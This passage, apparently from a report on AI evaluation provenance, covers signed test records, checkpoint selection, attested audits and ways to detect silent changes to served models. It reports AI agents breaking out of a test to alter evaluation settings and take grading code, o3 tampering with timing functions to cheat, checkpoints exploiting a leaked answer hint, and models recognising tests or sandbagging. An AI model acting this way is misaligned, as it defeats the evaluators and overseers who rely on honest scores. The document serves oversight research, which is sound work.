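    "promptsAndTools": {"systemPrompt": "sha256:d215...77be",
                        "tools": [], "temperature": 0.7,
                        "maxTokens": 2000},
    "test": {"name": "harmful-requests", "version": "2.3",
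             "sha256": "08ce...b914", "items": 400,
             "answersPerItem": 5, "usedToChooseCheckpoint": true},
    "grader": {"model": "sha256:ee41...5d07",
               "instructions": "sha256:7a9b...c260",
               "checkedByHand": 200, "handCheckAgreed": 194},
    "results": {"answers": 2000, "harmful": 58, "excluded": 0,
                "rawOutputs": "sha256:31fd...0e8a"},
    "conduct": {"ranBy": "Marlow safety team",
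                "started": "2026-09-21T09:10Z",
                "finished": "2026-09-21T13:35Z",
                "sameTestAlsoRunOn": ["candidate-1", "candidate-2"]}
  }
}
```

The subject's digest matches the one in the training record, so the approver can connect the test to the training run. The safety team signs with its own key, because if the training team held that key, it could sign a favourable report on its own work.

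Marlow turned its filters off, so the test measured the weights and the system prompt. The approver can't use the result to judge the filters, which need a separate test. "Precision" matters because Marlow will ship an 8-bit file, and nobody has run the test on that file yet.

The model gave 58 harmful answers out of 2,000, or 2.9%. But a persistent user can ask again, so the approver may prefer to know how many of the 400 requests got at least one harmful answer. If the harmful answers were clustered, as few as 12 requests (3%) could have produced them all. If each came from a different request, the number would be 58, or 14.5%. The safety team can't tell which from the summary and would have to check the raw outputs.

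Those outputs contain harmful text, so Marlow shouldn't publish them. It can show them to an auditor, who checks that they match the signed digest and regrades a sample.

### What developers disclose

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, some scores in the system card were worse than those of the preview version it replaced. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, explaining that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. Roon said the company had not updated the card because rapid progress meant it had to write more of these documents, and because the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to showcase their abilities.

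The second reason counts against using the earlier checkpoint, because a model that follows instructions badly fails at tasks it could otherwise do. The test is then more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Mowshowitz makes the related point that such tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a safety decision needs an upper bound. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model but had no substantive answer two days later, so his account is partly guesswork. For instance, he presumed that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tested the final version.

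OpenAI described its process more clearly for o3 and o4-mini. It ran tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final automated set on the versions it planned to launch. METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. Another group of outside testers received several checkpoints over time, but OpenAI combined their results, so readers can't tell whether the last checkpoint did better or worse than the first.

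xAI covers the question for Grok 4 Fast in one sentence, which states that all the evaluations used "a near-final release checkpoint". This is more candid than silence, and it applies to every score in the document. But "near-final" could mean that xAI later changed a few settings or that it ran another round of safety training.

Anthropic tested many checkpoints of Opus 4.6, as it had with Opus 4.5, to see how dangerous abilities developed during training. Pooled results from several checkpoints can reveal little about the final one. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from four models: two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a helpful-only version. If each contributed equally, only 250 transcripts came from the final model. Finding no sandbagging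 in 1,000 transcripts would suggest a rate below about 0.3%, compared with about 1.2% for 250.

By September 2026, developers described safeguards in much more detail. Anthropic again released one model in two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and reported on both. For many tests, OpenAI's Astra card states whether the safeguards were on. The security company Gray Swan tested a checkpoint with safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had access to a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two safeguarded configurations.

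| Model | Version tested | Safeguards during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | An earlier checkpoint for the dangerous-capability tests | Results with and without |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Intermediate checkpoints, then an automated set on launch candidates | Helpful-only and launch versions |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | One "near-final" checkpoint | On for refusal tests, off for weapons knowledge and hacking |
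| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Several checkpoints and the release candidate | Versions with and without safety training |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Near-final or pre-release checkpoints for some outside testers | Stated for many individual tests |

The descriptions of checkpoints have improved less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, a description no more exact than xAI's a year earlier. These companies identify checkpoints by their stage of development, so a reader can't tell which file was tested. Comparisons with older models have the same weakness, as OpenAI warns that its figures for those models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

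### When results from an earlier checkpoint carry over

Slow tests have to start before training ends if their results are to inform the release. Outside testers need days or weeks, and the developer often keeps training the model in the meantime. Repeating every test on the final checkpoint would delay the release, and any fix prompted by the new results would create another checkpoint to test.

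How well an early checkpoint's result applies to the final model depends on what the result showed. If the checkpoint can already help with a dangerous task, the approver should assume that the final model can too. If it can't, that is weaker evidence about the final model, because further training may add the ability. Later training can also strengthen a model's refusals or accidentally weaken them.

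The distance between a score and the threshold also matters. OpenAI tested Astra and a helpful-only version on protein prediction, where Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about coronaviruses entering cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. These differences are small compared with the gaps to OpenAI's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so only an unusually large change between versions would alter either conclusion. A result just under the threshold would need a new test. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, which is another reason to want a wide margin.

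Developers sometimes apply a conclusion about one model to another. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic argued partly by comparison with Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low risk from misalignment. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, and its tests showed no new worrying tendencies. The comparison is reasonable for abilities, because a stronger model gives a rough upper limit on what a weaker one can do. It works less well for tendencies, because a weaker model can be less honest, so Anthropic needed separate tests of Opus 5's behaviour.

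Suppose an outside firm had spent two weeks attacking Marlow's candidate 2 while the training team produced candidate 3. The firm could rerun 300 randomly chosen prompts that candidate 2 had handled safely. If candidate 3 also handles all 300 safely, the rate of new failures on such prompts is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no failures only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The training record supports this conclusion, since it shows that the two candidates differ only by further training steps on the same data. But the rerun would miss weaknesses that the firm's prompts didn't test, so a few hours of fresh attacks on candidate 3 would be worth paying for.

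### Choosing a checkpoint by its test results

Marlow ran the same test on all three candidates and sent the best one to the approver. Choosing the model this way weakens the result. A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 argued that if a developer tests many checkpoints, uses the results to steer the training, and stops when a checkpoint passes, then whatever it releases will have passed. That includes a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only in them, or one that had learned only the tested cases. The critic worried that the published results would look much the same for a deceptive model as for a safe one.

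A simple calculation shows the effect of selection alone. Suppose a developer makes 20 checkpoints, all of them unacceptable, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

This makes a pass weaker evidence. Suppose an acceptable checkpoint passes 95% of the time and an unacceptable one 5%. If the developer picks one checkpoint in advance, a pass is 19 times as likely when the checkpoint is acceptable as when it is unacceptable ($0.95 / 0.05$). If the developer tests 20 and announces only that at least one passed, the announcement is nearly certain when all 20 are acceptable and 64% likely when none are, a ratio of only about 1.6.

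The developer can restore much of the lost information by reporting the failures. Twenty unacceptable checkpoints would produce one pass on average, so a single pass after 19 failures looks like luck. Twenty passes out of 20 would be strong evidence that the training works. Marlow's record therefore lists the other candidates that were tested.

Checkpoints from one run share most of their training, so their results are not independent. If they share a flaw that the test misses, they may all pass or all fail together, which puts the chance of a lucky pass somewhere in the series below 64%. But developers change the training after a failure, and this can teach the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem. Each later checkpoint may then have more than a 5% chance of passing while still being unacceptable. No general formula accounts for both the shared training and the changes made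 after failures.

Anthropic's evaluators replied to the critic that they had not trained Opus 4 against a fixed set of alignment tests. Much of their work consisted of attacks they adapted as they went, and when training had drawn heavily on one test, they gave more weight to others. They argued that a model hiding bad intentions would probably have slipped up earlier in its development, when it was less capable, and that they had looked at checkpoints from that period. One of them conceded that repeatedly improving a model until the best attackers find nothing raises much the same problem at a higher level. The evaluators said they hadn't intended the assessment to prove that the model was safe. They thought Opus 4 lacked the ability to fake good behaviour consistently, an argument that will be less convincing for more capable models.

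A more direct remedy is for the developer to set some tests aside, choose a checkpoint without them, and run these held-out tests once at the end. In the example, if the lucky checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing an independent held-out test, the chance that an unacceptable model gets through both stages falls from 64% to about 3%. If the checkpoint fails and the developer fixes it and tries again, the held-out test becomes part of the selection. After three such rounds, the chance of passing the held-out test at least once would be about 14%. Marlow could register the digest of a held-out test in a transparency log before training ends, then log each use so that the approver can see how many times the test was run.

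OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after it had finished training Astra. In one, a second model blocks an action as unsafe, and the test measures whether the agent tries to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the obstacle was a warning such as a denied login, and Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These tests can't have influenced the training, so they are better evidence than tests used during training. For its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

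A model may still recognise a test it has never seen. Apollo Research found that Astra's output mentioned being evaluated in 51% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41% at one of the other high settings. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days for testing. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model's reasoning discusses how it will be graded much like tests whose questions leaked into training.

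### Attested evaluations and proofs of a score

The approver still has to trust that Marlow's safety team ran the test it describes. An outside evaluator would be more independent, but the two parties may not trust each other. Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and evaluators don't want to hand over questions that a developer could train on. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the test in a trusted execution environment. For Marlow, an audit of this kind could work as follows:

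1. Marlow and the evaluator both inspect the testing program and compute its expected measurement.
2. Each checks the hardware's report. Marlow then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
3. The program hashes the weights and questions, runs the test and grades the answers.
4. It releases the score and the digests in a signed statement, and keeps the weights and questions private.

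Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1. Larger models are now practical too. Candidate 3 needs 140 GB at 16 bits, and one B200 GPU has roughly 180 GB of usable memory, so the test could run on a single chip and avoid the unsolved problems of attesting many machines. The worst slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured in training on B200s was 24%, which would add only about an hour to Marlow's test of about four and a half hours.

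Protected hardware could also help count how many times a developer attempts an evaluation. If the questions exist only inside the protected program, the developer can't practise on them elsewhere. The program could write each attempt to a transparency log and wait for a receipt before releasing the score, so the developer couldn't hide failed attempts. The developer could still practise on similar questions of its own.

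Some evaluations don't fit this design well. Human attackers have to see the model's answers, and an agent that browses the web depends on computers outside the protected area. If a language model grades the answers, it also has to run inside the protected area, or the evaluator has to trust whoever runs it.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, but they take much longer. One prediction pass can cover a whole stored answer, because the model makes a prediction at every position in the text. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds per pass for their 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 2,000 answers would take about three days on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, candidate 3 would need about 16 days. It could need more, because its answers can be up to four times as long as the texts Liang and colleagues used.

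That might be acceptable for one important test with short answers, but it is far from practical for tests of agents, such as Astra's attempt on the browser, which ran for 29 hours with up to 64 helper agents. The developer would also have to prove the grader's work, which would take a similar amount of computation if the grader is another large model. A proof, like an attested result, only establishes the score of a particular model on a particular test, so the approver still has to judge whether the test was any good.

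### Keeping the record out of the model's reach

All these methods assume that the threat to the record comes from people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quoted that November in *AI #195*, some agents also reached OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. A settings file on those computers was therefore no longer reliable evidence of how OpenAI had meant to run the test or how the test ran.

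Models had interfered with their own scores before, on a smaller scale. OpenAI reports that METR found o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one task, which was to make a GPU program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Sometimes it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR gave successful cheating a score of zero, which it could do only because it had more information than the final score.

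A model can also exploit information that evaluators accidentally leave visible. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which protein designs bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim checkpoints saw the phrase "single_true" in a setting and inferred that there was only one. The problem was apparent in the transcripts and contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

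SLSA Level 3 requires a build platform to keep its signing key away from the people who write the build steps. An evaluation needs to be protected from the model in the same way. The model and its tools should run on one isolated machine, while the settings, the correct answers, the grader and the signing key stay on another that the model can't reach. The evaluator can sign the settings before the run and compare them with the live settings afterwards. If the outputs are sent to an append-only store as the model produces them, a later intruder can't rewrite them unnoticed.

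Protected hardware doesn't replace this separation, because an agent that finds a flaw in the testing program could change the results from inside without changing the measurement.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists the changes it made in that time, including stronger isolation, tighter network controls and more monitoring. OpenAI also began encrypting Astra's checkpoints and required new models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them internally. For the ExploitGym hacking test, it switched to a version that stays offline throughout and doesn't let the model install software. These steps mainly make it harder for a model to escape. To trust the scores, an evaluator also needs a copy of the settings and outputs that would remain intact if a model did escape.

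Marlow's assistant had no tools during its test and could only produce text. But another language model graded that text, and an answer containing something like "mark this response as safe" might influence the grade. The safety team checked 200 answers by hand and disagreed with the grader on six. The approver should ask to see those six answers and ask whether the grader missed harm in any of them.

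## Checking that the served model is the evaluated one

Marlow's safety team tested candidate 3 at 16 bits with the filters off. Customers will use an 8-bit file on a cloud company's machines, through an API that returns a model name with every answer. Whoever runs the servers chooses that name, and it can stay the same while the weights, the numerical format, the system prompt, the filters or the routing change. After any of these changes, the safety report may no longer describe what customers get.

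### One name, many versions

Some model names are aliases, which a developer can point to a new snapshot (one fixed version of a model) at any time. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` from May 2024 to December 2025. Applications that used the name switched to each new model without a change to their code. The first of these releases raised DeepSeek's score on a test of instruction-following from 63.9% to 77.6%, and the one in March 2025 raised its score on competition mathematics from 39.6% to 59.4%. After changes this large, a safety test from the month before would be weak evidence about the new model.

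DeepSeek scheduled the model name `deepseek-chat` for retirement in July 2026, but it has also reassigned its newer model names to different models. `deepseek-v4-flash` referred to a preview model in April and a retrained one from 31 July. From 10 September it temporarily pointed to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. DeepSeek announced all these changes, so an attentive customer could track them. The announcements give scores for coding, mathematics and similar abilities, but no results from safety tests.

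A developer can also promise that a model name will always refer to the same snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* described aliases that switched to a new snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and recommended fixed versions for finished products. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* now states that every ID since the Claude 4.6 generation refers to one fixed snapshot, even though the IDs no longer contain a date. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each token from the model's probabilities. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure.

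Such changes can do damage. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, xAI's Grok also ran on X with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed two of the alterations on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

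Two routes to the same model can apply different filters. DeepSeek's own app combines the model with safety checks, but its API reviews inputs and outputs only if developers turn that option on, which they have been able to do since November 2026. *The name is not the model* reports a less visible difference. Two routes serving a model under the same name and version string refused different requests. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged prompt. A caller couldn't tell whether the model had made up the rule or a hidden part of the serving route had supplied it.

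### What outsiders can confirm

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. They examined how far an outsider could follow such changes at nine model developers and seven hosting companies using public documents and ordinary API access. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and four additional questions for hosts.

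One rater gave all the scores, using more than 270 pieces of evidence and archived web pages from up to a year earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies separately, so it is unclear how closely two raters would have agreed.

The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI came first with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20, and Meta came last with 8. Cohere has no chatbot comparable to the others', so two points were out of its reach, and as a percentage its score is slightly higher than OpenAI's. These totals add up very different things, such as how much notice a company gives before retiring a model and whether its safety report names the model tested. The answers to individual questions are more informative:

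| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in the API | 9 |
| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A public list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot available in the API | 1, partially |
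| A way to confirm that an API response came from the evaluated artefact | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 partly links the evaluated model to the released one. It states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is more typical. It doesn't connect the models it names, `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, to the dated snapshots offered in the API, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

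No developer let outsiders confirm the source of a response, because even a dated identifier is only the provider's own statement. Whenever all the developers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples, so these zeros are more convincing than the results of a quick search. They stress that a low score shows a lack of public evidence and is not evidence of misconduct.

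The same model name can also mean different things at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's API does not apply that filter. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. A safety notice about a model Anthropic has retired could therefore still matter to Amazon's customers.

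*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of thirteen providers presented at ICML 2026, checked public documentation for three things: a version name for the evaluated model, an identifier for the served version that users can see through the API, and a clear account of which changes call for new tests or limit older safety claims. No provider documented all three.

The audit also included four small experiments on live systems. They tested safety responses that redirect the user instead of refusing, differences between endpoints (the addresses through which users reach a model) serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and repeated deterministic prompts over 30 days. Behaviour varied across response type, serving context, language and time. The comparisons between endpoints and over time are the most relevant to whether the system changed.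 A fixed model can behave differently in two languages, so the language experiment mainly shows that an evaluation in English may not apply to people using other languages. None of the four experiments could identify the cause of a difference.

The provider's contract may restrict an outsider who wants to investigate further. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five prohibit customers from building competing products, with wording broad enough to discourage testing. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Marlow is a paying customer of the cloud company, so it can ask for a contract that gives it the right to test.

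### Watching an API for changes

A model that picks its words partly at random gives different answers to the same prompt, so a different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, avoid this problem by using the probabilities behind the answer. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and ask the API for the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

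Those numbers also fluctuate a little between identical requests, because other users' requests and the choice of GPU affect the rounding. The test therefore collects several responses before and after a possible change and averages the log probability of each of the $n$ tokens seen. If the averages for token $i$ are $\bar a_i$ before and $\bar b_i$ after, the difference between the two periods is

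$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

A computer then repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two periods and recalculates $S$. If very few shuffles give an $S$ as large as the original, the system has probably changed.

With ten responses from each period, the method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 290 altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that compares the wording of longer answers. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any method.

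Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. This low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. At Chutes, another host, the rate was 0.8. The test can't distinguish new weights from a new GPU driver, so the changes it detects aren't necessarily model substitutions.

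Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. A test that is wrong 1% of the time, run every hour, would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint. A monitor should use a much stricter threshold or repeat the test before anyone acts on the result.

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found them on only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Their 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the minimum temperature (the setting that controls randomness), an ordinary prompt always produces the same first token, usually even after a small change to the model, but a tiny change can break a near-tie.

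The software finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs tested. If a model used to choose each of two tokens half the time, ten identical answers in a row would happen by chance only about once in 500 attempts, so ten requests can be enough to raise suspicion that the model has changed. B3IT costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only answers. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

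Both methods compare a system with its own earlier state. If Marlow's cloud company had loaded candidate 2 by mistake on the first day, every later check would show no change.

### Comparing the API with a trusted copy

Detecting that an API has served the wrong model from the start requires a trusted copy of the right one. Marlow has its own 8-bit file, which it can run to compare the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make this comparison. For each prompt, the tester generates many answers with the trusted copy, gives each a numerical score, and finds where the API's single answer ranks among them. If both systems run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the models probably differ if too many of the API's answers rank near the top or bottom.

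A provider can make substitution harder to notice by answering only some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers complicate the test as well, because they choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts. A test that treats every such difference as cheating would accuse many of them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for this variation. It scores each answer by how surprising it is to the genuine model:

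$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability at temperature $T$. $H_t$ is the average surprise to expect at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. A typical answer scores near 0, and a score above 3 should be rare. The test has four steps:

1. Send the API 200 ordinary prompts and score each answer with the trusted copy.
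2. Find the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. This cancels out settings that shift all the answers together.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with the highest that the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, the test raises an alarm if more than seven of the 200 answers score above 3. If the provider substitutes another model 10% of the time, about 20 answers will come from it, and roughly eight of these have to stand out. The chance of detection depends heavily on the substitute:

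| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same series | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Previous release, from an outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous release, from an outside host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

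The bottom row is the most worrying for a safety evaluation, because the previous release is the model a provider is most likely to leave running by accident. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't improve the result in that row.

False alarms were rare on 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. The highest rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. A customer who tested the worst endpoint every week would still get three or four false alarms a year. Each test cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes in their short-answer tests. They had to adapt both methods for this comparison, so the methods' own designers might get better results.

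The test is also designed to answer a narrower question than Marlow's. It counts some compressed versions of a model as legitimate, and the endpoints serving Qwen at 4 bits passed nearly every time. If the cloud company compressed Marlow's 8-bit file further, the test might well miss it. The test did flag one endpoint, which adds its own system prompt, in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. This is a false alarm for someone checking that they got the model they paid for, but it is useful to someone checking whether a safety evaluation still applies.

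### What an operator can hide

All these tests depend on answers that the operator controls. An operator that recognised the hourly "x", or the random strings that B3IT sends, could route those requests to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. It could also invent log probabilities. Zhu and colleagues designed their test without recognisable patterns to make such rerouting harder, and Mei and colleagues likewise use ordinary prompts. Marlow could go further by sending tests from several customer accounts, mixed with real traffic.

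Ordinary prompts make the tests harder to recognise, but they cover only ordinary behaviour. If an operator changed how the assistant answers questions about medicines, for example, the change would affect few of the answers to 200 prompts about code, mathematics and everyday matters, and a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase would affect none of them.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude to compare with the one a company serves. They can look for changes over time but can't check whether the model first served was the evaluated one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests for substituted models, finds that those based on outputs have serious limits, and suggests protected hardware as a possible solution.

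### Fixed versions and stated formats

Some providers already offer simpler help, such as version IDs. On the hosting platform Replicate, anyone who retrains a model, fixes its code or updates a library publishes the result as a new version, according to Replicate's *Model versions*. For most models, callers must specify a 64-character version ID. Abraham and Bucknall describe this ID as a digest of the content and found that old versions remain available. They consider the ID the strongest link between evaluation and service in their sample, and argue that an evaluator who records it can later verify that the served artefact is identical.

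A caller who requests a particular version from Replicate receives answers, not the model files, and so has to trust Replicate to load that version. A version ID protects customers from unannounced updates if the host is honest, but offers much less protection if it isn't. Many of the models people are likely to use also lack a version ID. Replicate's *Official models* describes more than 100 models, including Meta's Llama 3 70B, that customers call without a version and that Replicate keeps up to date.

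Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to state the numerical format of its models. Its *Available models* lists a format for 13 of its 20 chat models. For example, Together AI runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, a competing host, did not disclose the format it uses for the same weights. Since Together AI can publish this information, the other hosts probably could too.

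The format alone doesn't show how much quality a model has lost. According to Together AI, compression after training works well down to 8-bit floating-point numbers but becomes less accurate with 4-bit integers, while a model trained in a 4-bit format from the start, such as DeepSeek-V4, loses nothing when served in that format. Marlow should ask the cloud company for the loaded file's digest as well as its format, since many different files could be described as "8-bit".

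The same problem arises when researchers try to repeat work that used a hosted model. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that authors attach a small set of test prompts to any paper whose main claims depend on such a model. The prompts would check properties that ought to stay the same, such as whether the model refuses a particular request. Later readers could run them to see whether the service still behaves as it did.

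### Attested serving

Protected hardware could give customers evidence that doesn't depend on the cloud company's word. Marlow could combine the methods it might use for training and evaluation:

1. The serving program starts in a trusted execution environment and hashes the 8-bit file, the system prompt, the filters and the settings.
2. It generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
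3. The processor signs a report containing the program's measurement, the digests and the public key.
4. The customer's software checks the report against a list of approved values, then encrypts its requests so that only that program can read them.

Without the last step, the cloud company could show customers a report from one machine and send their requests to another. The 8-bit file would fit on a single B200 GPU, but the largest commercial models need many GPUs and would be harder to attest.

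The report would cover only what runs inside the protected area. If the cloud company filtered answers elsewhere, customers would have to rely on its description of the filter. The cloud company's physical access to the chips also weakens this evidence, just as Tern's access would weaken an attestation of its own pretraining.

Attestation does not have to reveal the system prompt or the filters. If Marlow adds a random number to the prompt before hashing it, as it would to hide its training settings, customers can see from the digest that the prompt has changed but cannot read it. Marlow would still have to decide which changes to approve and which need a new safety test.

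### Changes that should trigger a new test

Abraham and Bucknall object that governance rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without tying the words to measurable behaviour. They propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
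| Drift | A large enough change in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The example thresholds are only illustrations. The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it has changed a filter. The other two require testing, and a provider can't know whether a model has gained a dangerous ability until it has done part of the evaluation. A workable system would probably run a short drift test after every component change and use the result to decide whether to run a longer evaluation.

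*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple measure of drift between two versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal. Suppose Marlow ran its 400 harmful requests on both candidate 3 and the served system, and the served system answered 12 that candidate 3 had refused and refused 12 that candidate 3 had answered. The refusal rate would be unchanged, but $D$ would be $24/400$, or 6%. The safety team could then read the 12 new answers.

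Marlow's test uses a temperature of 0.7, so some outcomes would differ even between two runs of candidate 3. The team should measure this normal variation first, because a 6% difference means little if 5% is normal. The measure also misses changes in content, such as an answer that used to be correct and is now wrong. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately and testing each update on fresh prompts as well as a permanent set.

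Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss small changes that add up. A provider could make ten changes that each alter 1% of outcomes, and together they might alter almost 10%. Marlow should compare every new version with the one that its safety team last evaluated in full.

A model that tested well before an update still needs testing afterward. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from theory and experiments, that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update. Some future models may not have distinct updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that keep learning while they serve users. A provider would have to test those models for drift on a schedule.

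Providers have reason to resist such rules because repeating a full evaluation after every change could delay urgent safety fixes. The proposed triggers reduce these delays by requiring only a log entry for many changes. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that rules in aviation and medicine already require companies to disclose certain changes and repeat certain tests, though they don't claim the risks are the same.

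Disclosure could also help attackers. If a company announces that it has changed its filter for questions about explosives, people will try to find out why. A fixed reporting window gives the company time to finish the repair before announcing it. The company could also put a digest of the change in a transparency log immediately and publish the details later.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Once a provider knows the prompts and the threshold, it can keep its answers to those prompts stable while the model changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but they accept that this won't eliminate the problem. They also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, since outside testers can't catch gaming if the terms of service forbid them to test for it.

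### What EU law requires after a change

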